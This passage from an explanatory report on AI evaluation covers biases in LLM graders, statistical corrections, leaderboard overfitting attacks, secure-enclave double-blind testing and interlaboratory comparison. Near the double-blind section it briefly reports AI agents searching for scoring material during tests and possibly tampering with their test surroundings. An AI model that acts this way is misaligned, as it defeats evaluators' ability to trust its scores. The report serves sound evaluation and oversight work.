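independent votes. With a correlation of 0.44, nine graders are worth 2.0 votes, five are worth 1.8, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

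*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found about that much overlap in a real panel. Its nine graders were worth roughly two independent votes, and the majority was no more accurate than the best single grader. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Two benchmarks that use the same grader can also agree with each other because they share its errors.

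A grader's errors can reverse a ranking, just as errors in a model-written answer key can. Suppose a grader answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, gets 800 right, and passes any response that matches its own. Model A gets the same 800 right plus 50 more, and model B gets the same 800 right plus 100 more. A's 150 wrong answers all match the grader's wrong answers, so A scores 95%. B has only 100 such matches, so it scores 90%. The grader ranks A above B, although A answered 85% of the questions correctly and B answered 90%.

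Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if every tested model is right wherever the grader is right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but the ranking was still badly out of order when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, to grade ten leading models on that test.

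A grader can have high average agreement with people and still misjudge the gap between two models. If it agrees with people on 95% of responses, its errors could in the worst case raise one model's score by five points and lower the other's by five. The grader would then be certain to rank the two models correctly only if their true scores differed by more than ten points.

### Preference for a model's own answers

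Many studies have found that graders favour responses from the same model, a bias known as self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a grader ranks its own answer to a medical question with how other graders rank the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Removing the rubric did not weaken this self-preference, and telling the graders which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference under detailed rubrics, for both medical answers and code. The effect was stronger for outputs that the grader identified as its own.

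Much of the measured bias may have little to do with authorship. A grader that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for this. Where the grader's own response was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally poor response from another model. If the grader chose that response just as often, authorship could not explain the choice.

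On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On a set of everyday requests, though, Gemma 2 9B chose its own worse response 43.5% of the time, and subtracting the control still left a bias of 22.9 percentage points. All the models in these experiments are now old.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models grade selections instead of written text, so that writing style couldn't reveal authorship. Self-preference disappeared when the selections carried no labels. But models scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, regardless of who had made it. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy and sensible precaution, though it would have removed little of the bias in the medical study.

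This is probably because a model's mistakes affect both its writing and its grading. If a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, it will write that dose in its answer and then mark that answer correct. The score will be too high, and only a grader without the same mistake would correct it.

Such a grader may be hard to find, because earlier research described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that graders also favour other models that behave like them. The evidence on models from the same developer is mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models graded smaller ones from their own family. Compared with the other graders, Gemma scored models from its own family 3.8 points higher and Llama 2.6 points higher, while Qwen scored its own 2.8 points lower. An evaluator therefore cannot apply a standard correction for family bias,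 and has to check each grader against human verdicts on each model.

### Correcting for known error rates

Giving an AI grader less to judge can reduce its errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a test in which a program first checks the facts, such as whether the agent created a file. The AI grader judges only matters such as the clarity of a message, and it cannot overrule the program. The test's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19.

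When the grader has to judge everything, an evaluator can measure its error rates and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lenient grader that passes 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, a model that is right 40% of the time scores 54% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30.

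The correction used for AI detectors above, which comes from disease screening, also applies here. The evaluator takes the raw score, subtracts the share of wrong responses that the grader passes, and divides the result by the difference between the grader's pass rates for correct and wrong responses. For the weaker model, this gives (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 40%.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the rates when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged whether two comments by different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. If such a model flags 10% of a large collection, the corrected share is 8.1%. But three errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If it were 6% rather than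 3%, the corrected share would be 4.9%.

A bigger danger is a grader that barely distinguishes right responses from wrong ones. Youden's J measures this ability as the pass rate for right responses minus the pass rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes both equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a J of 0.1 turns a one-point error in the raw score into a ten-point error in the corrected score.

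J can also differ between the models being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded any result in Gemma's favour. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so an evaluator who had tested the grader only on Qwen's answers would not have detected the problem.

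Chemists would call this a failure of commutability, since a calibration that works on one kind of sample fails on another. Fiedler recommends publishing J for every model and making a weaker claim, or none, where J is low.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method avoids error rates altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many cheap predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. For a test score, the estimate is

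grader's pass rate on all items + average (human verdict − grader's verdict) on the labelled items

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias.

Suppose an AI grader passes 70% of a model's 10,000 responses. People and the grader both judge another 500 responses, chosen at random. The grader passes 12% of these that people fail, people pass 4% that the grader fails, and they agree on the rest. The grader's pass rate on the 500 is therefore 8 points higher than people's, so subtracting 8 points from 70% gives an estimate of 62% for the share people would pass.

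Its variance has one part from each term:

0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 10,000 + (0.12 + 0.04 − 0.08²) ÷ 500 = 0.000021 + 0.000307

The square root of the total gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 500 labelled responses, so another 10,000 grader verdicts would hardly reduce it. The raw score of 70% has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so it looks far more precise than the corrected score, even though it is eight points off.

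If people passed 62% of the 500 human-labelled items, those labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points. Reducing the error to 1.8 points without the grader would take about 720 human labels, so 10,000 grader verdicts reduce it as much as a little over 200 extra human labels would. The table compares this with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Human labels alone that would be as precise |
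|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels, no grader | 2.2 | 500 |
| Error-rate correction | 2.6 | 350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 | 720 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.7 | 850 |

Error-rate correction also gives 62%, but in this example it is less precise than using the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than error-rate correction in large samples. Prediction-powered inference can still do worse than the human labels alone if the grader is poor enough. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixed this with a tuned version that gives worse graders less weight. The best weight in the example is about two-thirds.

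Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random sample of the tested model's own responses, so every new model requires new labels. Error-rate correction may be able to reuse an old labelled set, because Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the labelled set has a different mix of right and wrong responses. However, the grader's error rates must stay the same, and they did not in the biology example. In that example, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, three times the true difference.

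### How many human labels a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on these savings: using the grader can at most halve the number of human labels an evaluator needs, however many grader verdicts are available. The limit applies if the grader agrees with the human verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 responses right and the grader gives 100 wrong verdicts. The grader is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong responses and 100 of the right ones. Half of its fails are then false alarms, but only human checking can reveal that proportion. With this grader, each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it. If the grader instead passes 50 wrong responses and fails 50 right ones, each human label is worth at most 1.25.

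In general, a grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between its verdicts and people's. In the 10,000-response example, the grader agrees with people on 84% of responses and the model passes only 62%, so the limit of two does not apply, but the maximum is still only 1.76. A standard error of one point would take about 2,360 human labels without the grader and at least 1,340 with it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides formulas for calculating these numbers before a study begins.

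The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random choice of responses for people to label, and an unbiased estimate. A more accurate grader raises the limit, from two times to four times if it makes half as many errors as the tested model. Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU and on a chatbot test, and it exceeded two only when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

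They also suggest ways around the limit. An evaluator could divide the responses into groups and sample each one separately, though in their tests this rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same sampling without a grader. Larger savings are possible where grading is much easier than the task. For example, comparing a response with a well-checked answer key is easier than finding the answer, so paying experts to certify the key could save human grading later.

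*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) accepts a little bias in return for less random error. Its method uses the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, and keeps the estimates within it. The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it also grouped responses by the grader's confidence. These gains are equivalent to having very roughly 10% and 40% more human labels, so they do not change the order of magnitude of the number needed. They do not contradict the theorem, which covers only unbiased methods.

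New models are often better than the available graders, so the limit applies most strongly to the models people most want to test. An evaluator should plan for several hundred human labels per model, and more if the models perform similarly.

### Control samples for graders

Hospital laboratories run control samples with known values alongside patients' samples so that they notice quickly if an instrument drifts. An evaluator could similarly add responses that experts have confirmed as right or wrong to every batch sent to an AI grader, without identifying them as controls.

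Suppose the grader in the example normally passes 94 of 100 known good responses and 32 of 100 known bad ones. After the developer updates the grader, it passes 48 of the bad ones. Chance would typically move that count by no more than about 5, so the evaluator should stop and investigate. Without these controls, the evaluator would see only that the model's raw score had risen from 70% to 76%. Subtracting the old eight-point bias would then give 68%, although the model's true score is still 62%.

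Graders need to be tested on both known-good and known-bad responses, because a grader that fails everything would catch every bad one. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, ran both tests on the free version of ChatGPT, using organic chemistry results prepared by an instructor. One version was sound and five contained a planted error, such as an impossible scale for the experiment. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors when asked for a routine evaluation. It caught the other two after being told that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, but not what. It also raised speculative doubts about the sound version, though it calculated the yield correctly. Six conversations are too few to estimate error rates, but they show how much the wording of the request can matter.

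The controls that a grader is supposed to fail should be real mistakes by recent models, since a grader that catches blank or absurd responses may still pass a plausible wrong one. They also have to stay secret, or a later grader may be trained on them. Even well-chosen controls only reveal changes in the grader. They can't show how it will grade a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes, so that model's responses still need fresh human labels.

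### When the human labels are not fully human

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. The most damaging mistakes are the ones that match the grader's, and labellers who consult a chatbot are likely to make them.

Suppose the labellers in the example copy a chatbot's verdict on half of the 500 responses, and the chatbot always agrees with the grader. The share of responses that only the grader passes then appears to be 6% instead of 12%, and the share that only people pass appears to be 2% instead of 4%. The estimate rises from 62% to 66%, and its standard error falls from 1.8 points to 1.3. The 95% interval runs from about 63% to 69% and misses the true score. Copying therefore makes the estimate less accurate while making it look more precise. If the labellers copied every verdict, the estimate would be the raw 70%, and the grader would appear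 to have no bias.

Some studies knowingly use AI labels as a reference. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 folders of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

When the reference comes from an AI, it can also be impossible to tell a grader's bias from good judgement. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for graders' preference for long answers. It used Nectar, a data set in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt. The correction lowered the grader's success at finding the top two answers from 58% to 52%. But GPT-4 also tended to rank longer answers higher, so a grader with the same preference would look better without the correction. The longer answers may really have been better,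 as they were in a set of summaries that people had scored, but only human rankings could show whether that was true of Nectar.

Evaluators can test for copying by having some labellers work under supervision, without access to a chatbot or the grader's verdicts. In the example, supervised labellers would disagree with the grader on 16% of responses and unsupervised labellers on 8%. With 500 responses in each group, that difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

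## Keeping test data unseen

An inspector can use a kilogram weight for decades because it does not change the apples being weighed. Using a test item can change what it measures, because if the item reaches a developer's training data, the next model may already know the answer. Evaluators should therefore treat test items as a supply that runs down with use, like the water in a NIST reference bottle, where 250 millilitres is enough for 25 checks of 10 millilitres each. Test items are harder to keep track of than the water, because a laboratory can see how much water is left but a spent item looks the same as a fresh one.

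### How a test set runs down

A test item can leak before anyone has used it. A question writer who asks a chatbot to check a draft sends that draft to an AI company. Later, graders and auditors read the item, and the developer of any commercial model that an evaluator tests over the internet can read it too. An evaluator could log each time a person or machine outside the team receives an item.

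The ledger should also count every score the evaluator gives out, because scores leak information even when nobody outside sees an item. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports exact scores. A contestant submits a set of answers, changes the first one and submits again. The change in score shows which answer is right. By repeating this for each question, the contestant can get the whole answer key in about 1,000 submissions.

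Another method raises the score with fewer submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the kept submissions did. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random submissions to the 1,000-question contest, the final entry should score about 57%, but it would still score 50% on other questions. The gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions, so making the test four times as long halves the gain. Rounding the scores helps little, since the method still works on 4,000 questions if the organiser rounds to the nearest 1.6 points.

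Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one. Random submissions then reveal very little, because few of them set a record. When Blum and Hardt applied this rule to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, the ranking barely changed. Ordinary scoring had done little harm in that contest. Contestants who react only to clear improvements learn about as much from ordinary scores as they would under the rule.

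Many AI benchmarks lack this protection because they report several scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that a model with a mediocre average can still be the best at some mixture of mathematics, coding and translation, so there are many more records to set. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the test reports one score, and with the square root if it reports enough separate scores. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the number of items needed with one score and multiplies it by ten with enough separate scores.

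Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two real models, and the final entry combined the rules that had done well. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. In 95% of trials, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The difference varied a lot between benchmarks. The rates were 99% and under 1% on HELM Lite, but 88% and 76% on LiveBench.

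The attacks took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than a custodian would normally accept from one developer. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development does similar damage.

A developer can also benefit from luck without attacking anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, and published the best result. If 27 variants would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and their luck is independent, the best will score about 73% on a 1,000-item test. Variants of one model share much of their luck, so the real gain would be smaller. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this bias with a method that chooses the winner on some items, scores it on others,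 and repeats this over many random splits.

An evaluator therefore has to limit the release of scores as well as test items. A reasonable rule might be to allow each developer two runs per year and withhold the scores for individual tasks until the evaluator retires the items.

### Who holds the questions and who holds the model

Five arrangements are in use or being tried out. They differ mainly in who can read the questions and who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so developers of proprietary models guard them closely.

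| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of the test queries the model online | The owner and, in principle, the developer | The developer |
| A neutral custodian runs the model | The custodian and whoever supplied the data | The custodian and the developer |
| Double-blind test | The evaluator | The developer, with a copy in an encrypted machine |
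| Questions newer than the model | Everyone, once the test starts | The developer |
| Rotating reserve | The owner, and possibly developers for the batch in use | Depends on how the owner runs the tests |

The first arrangement is the cheapest, since the owner pays only for using the model. If the weights are public, the owner can run the model on its own computers without sending the questions to anyone. If the model is proprietary, the owner has to send the questions through the developer's application programming interface (API), the channel by which outside programs use a model. Many developers promise not to keep such data, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise is kept.

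The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, keep two hidden test sets. They use a "semi-private" set on commercial models and never send the other through a commercial API, because a developer that kept the questions could have its staff or a stronger model work out many of the answers. The best-protected set therefore goes unused on the models that people most want to test. Bucknall and colleagues note that this restriction is why OpenAI's o3 model took only the semi-private test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) also gives a semi-private result for the puzzles' successor, ARC-AGI-2.

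NIST has avoided this problem in face recognition, where it has run tests since 2000. Developers send it compiled software, which NIST runs on its own computers against visa photographs, police mugshots and other pictures that the developers never see. It also limits how often each developer can submit, which reduces how much they can learn from their scores. This works partly because a face-recognition program is small enough to send to NIST and runs on ordinary processors. The largest language models need many specialised chips, and a stolen copy would be worth far more.

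### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The blind-testing programme that NIST opened in the summer of 2026 extends the face-recognition approach to other AI models. It has two kinds of volunteer (NIST, 2026). A data provider contributes a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how well leading models do on the task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the institute protects the datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret, and publishes the results.

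In the first three tasks, a model interprets images. One uses charts from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The table combines the task descriptions in NIST's *AITE Overview* with the scores in its *AITE Test Results*.

| Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example model, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the probabilities that a chart shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
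| Decide whether a program identified all the given DNA variants correctly | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The evaluation period opened in August 2026, according to NIST, but the only results so far are for this one example, an open model from autumn 2025. On the DNA task, tossing a coin would give an average error rate of 0.5. The model's whole interval lies above that, so reversing all its answers would have improved its score. If the quantum-dot score is an average over the three probabilities, as is usual, always answering one-third for each would give at most 0.22, also better than the model's score. On the public safety task, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom, so NIST would struggle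 to rank two good models.

NIST plans to expand its testing in four phases. It will start by adding very few tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners. It will then broaden the kinds of task, next add large numbers of tests and models, and finally keep expanding as new needs appear. The phases have no dates because their timing depends on NIST's capacity and the number of volunteers. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically. For now, it warns that a score on the current tasks may not carry over to new data.

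This design can fail in several ways. Developers of the strongest models may not take part, because using a neutral intermediary means giving up some control, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. A data provider knows the answers to its own test, so its models should not compete on it. The custodian also has to pay for staff and expensive computers.

A government custodian can also stop publishing. The Trump administration reportedly told a body that evaluates advanced AI systems to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The body is affiliated with the US Commerce Department, which also includes NIST. Later in the year, the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary AI testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit,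 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. NIST still publishes the results of its own programme, but a buyer in another country might prefer a custodian that answers to more than one government.

### The double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced a test meant to hide the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

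The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. After a normal online test, MLCommons could have claimed they were still unseen only by trusting Google.

The test ran in a secure enclave, a section of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs this fingerprint, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The signed statement is called an attestation. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

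1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave on a cloud provider's machine. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side requests the attestation and checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the prompts and its own code. Both use encrypted connections.
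4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either side may black out trade secrets, if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to one or both of them, as agreed in advance.
6. The enclave shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

In the AVERI test, only AVERI could decrypt the responses, and its staff graded them.

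An earlier trial had much less at stake. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried out an enclave in 2024, in a run that took under two hours. The model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for both this trial and the 2026 pilot, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial used public material. The 2026 pilot is therefore the first evidence that two organisations will put real secrets into such a system.

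The pilot did not prove that Google was unable to read the prompts, although the announcement says it did. An evaluator who uses an enclave has to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not to conspire. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The code that ran the model contained proprietary parts that nobody outside Google could inspect, because replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its fingerprint matched the published source.

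Trask and colleagues report all of these gaps, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing it could not inspect all the code. The pilot probably made an accidental leak very unlikely, which matters because accidents may be more common than deliberate cheating. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat. Running the next test on another company's cloud would be an obvious improvement.

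Researchers also keep finding flaws in enclaves, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's behaviour. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' chips so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, since a thief needs to break into only one of the enclaves.

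Hiding the prompts does not stop a developer from submitting an unusually well-behaved version of its model. Schnabl and colleagues' design therefore publishes fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data with the result. A customer who later uses the model in an enclave can check that it is the version that was tested.

Their prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors. Running a small model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Newer graphics chips have encryption built in, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%. Most of the effort in double-blind testing now goes into legal agreements and code review.

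The pilot also used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many linked together. The model was over a year old, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025. Trask and colleagues give no scores, perhaps partly because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish AILuminate results that MLCommons has not issued itself. More tests could follow, since NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to research such methods with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026).

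AI agents have searched for scoring material while being tested, so the custodian has to keep the answer key and grading code from the tested system as well as its developer. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with its surroundings, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the chip takes the fingerprint as the software loads, so the enclave would have to take it again during the test to detect a later change.

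### Questions newer than the model

Test questions don't need a vault or encrypted chips if their answers became known only after the model was trained. Biologists have used this approach since 1994 in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) contest. About every two years, the organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have just measured or will soon measure but have not published. Teams receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and have days or weeks to predict its shape. Assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made which prediction.

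CASP keeps its answers secret and takes them from physical experiments, which makes them a strong reference. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, nobody could attribute the result to leaked answers. The contest depends on laboratories willing to hold back their results for a while, and each round has roughly a hundred proteins at most. These are proteins that laboratories happen to be studying, not a random sample.

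It can be hard to tell which questions are new to a language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025. A question about September 2025 could therefore be new to the model in one subject but not in another. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using only events from after the model's release, but has to record the exact version, because developers update models after releasing them. The evaluator also has to switch off web search, unless the test is partly meant to measure searching.

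The larger drawback is that the work never ends, because a test set of this kind is out of date as soon as a new model comes out. Last year's scores are also hard to compare with this year's because the questions differ.

### Rotating a reserve

The owner of a large pool of test questions can keep most of them locked away and use one batch at a time. Suppose every test run has a 1% chance of leaking the questions it uses. If the owner uses the whole pool of 5,000 questions in each of 50 runs, there is a 39% chance of at least one leak, which would spoil the whole pool. If the owner divides the pool into five batches and uses each for ten runs, any one batch has about a 10% chance of leaking, and a leak spoils only that batch.

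Smaller batches make each score less precise. For a model that gets 70% of items right, the standard uncertainty from sampling is 0.6 points with 5,000 items and 1.4 points with 1,000. The owner also has to show that a new batch is as hard as the old one. It can do this without exposing the test items by running open models on its own computers.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US collection that began in 2020 with chest scans of COVID-19 patients. It publishes most of its images so that developers can train on them, and keeps a smaller part hidden for independent tests. It puts all of a patient's images in the same set and balances the two sets by characteristics such as age and sex. Outsiders can therefore study public data similar to the hidden data, and may notice problems that affect both.

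That similarity between published and hidden items is a risk for some AI benchmarks. As with the MuSR puzzles, training on copies of the published items can raise scores on the hidden ones, so hidden items from the same writers or program may be less useful as a test even before anyone sees them. The risk is smaller for scans, because a model that has learned to recognise pneumonia from thousands of published scans has learned the task doctors want it to do.

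### Secrecy and scrutiny

Keeping test data secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, as with FrontierMath's mostly private problems. Publication rules can make it harder still. MLCommons' ban on unofficial results prevents people from advertising misleading scores, but it could also prevent a researcher from publishing a result that contradicts an official one.

Secrecy about how a test works can still be worthwhile. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which knew the US emissions test procedure in enough detail to write software that detected the test from the car's steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The cars controlled their emissions properly only during the test. But secrecy can also make it harder for developers, who know their models best, to help evaluators find problems. After an outside audit of one of its models,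 Anthropic wrote that it could have helped more if it had known more about the auditors' approach.

Evaluators can disclose a lot about a test without showing any of its items. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), recommends giving enough information for others to understand and trust the results. For a hidden test, this could include who wrote the questions, how experts checked the answers, and how many models have already taken the test. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator that the answer key is sound, but there are four ways to reduce that reliance.

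**Delayed release.** The owner publishes each batch after retiring it, along with the answer key and the models' responses. Outsiders can then correct the key and recalculate every score. NIST's genome consortium did something similar after its 2016 challenge. But buyers may have relied on a wrong score for a year or two before a batch's release.

A second body can audit the test before it goes into use. Its independent experts sign a confidentiality agreement and re-answer a random sample of the items without consulting a chatbot. This finds errors early but adds people who could leak the items. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators, which would give outsiders some assurance about evaluations they cannot inspect.

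**Published samples.** The test's owner can publish a few items for anyone to examine, though those items are then no longer unseen. If it publishes 50 of 1,000 items and readers find three wrong answers, the estimated error rate is 6%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%. A sample of this size can reveal a very bad answer key but is too small to certify a good one. The estimate is also worthless if the owner chose the 50 items it was surest of.

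In a **cryptographic commitment**, the owner publishes a fingerprint of every test item and its answer before the first test. Nobody can work back from the fingerprints to the items, but once the owner releases an item, anyone can recompute its fingerprint and confirm that neither the question nor the answer has changed. The owner must add a random string to each item before computing its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone who had seen a yes-or-no question could compute the fingerprints for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

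A commitment proves only that the answer key has not changed, so the key may still contain wrong answers. It is most useful together with a published sample. If the owner commits to all 1,000 items and a public lottery then picks 50 to release, the owner cannot choose the cleanest items or secretly fix them first. The owner gives up little beyond those 50 items, so any owner of a large hidden test could reasonably do this.

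Evaluators can never publish some test questions, even after retiring them. For example, publishing even a sample of 50 questions from a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be dangerous. For such a test, a second body whose experts have security clearance has to check the answers.

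## Comparing results between laboratories

Outsiders who can't see a test have more reason to believe a score if a second laboratory tested the same model and got the same result. Metrologists have compared results since 1889, when the BIPM reported how far each country's copies of the metre and the kilogram differed from the originals. Government institutes began comparing their results on AI models in 2024.

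### Key comparisons

National metrology institutes test each other through key comparisons. *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System* (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025) reviews this system. A committee of specialists appoints one institute as the pilot laboratory. The pilot writes a protocol specifying what participants will measure and how they will report it, and the committee approves the protocol before anyone starts. The pilot then sends one artefact, such as a microphone or a metal weight, to each participant in turn. Each institute measures it and returns a result with a full uncertainty budget. The pilot also keeps re-measuring the artefact, because damage, such as from a fall, would make good laboratories appear to disagree.

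The pilot calculates a reference value from all the valid results. An institute's degree of equivalence is its result minus that value, together with the uncertainty of the difference. The participants check the draft report, the committee approves it, and BIPM publishes it in an open database. Countries rely on these differences when they accept each other's calibration certificates under the Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) set up in 1999.

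A key comparison tests the stated uncertainties as well as the values. Institutes normally state 95% intervals, so about one result in twenty should miss the reference value even if everyone is honest and competent. When seven institutes calibrated the same microphones, about 94% of the results agreed with the reference values within their uncertainties. In a 2013 comparison of instruments that measure charged particles in air, some laboratories' results were further from the reference values than their stated uncertainties, and the laboratories had to look for errors they had not accounted for, such as a wrong air flow. Many institutes did better in two later rounds.

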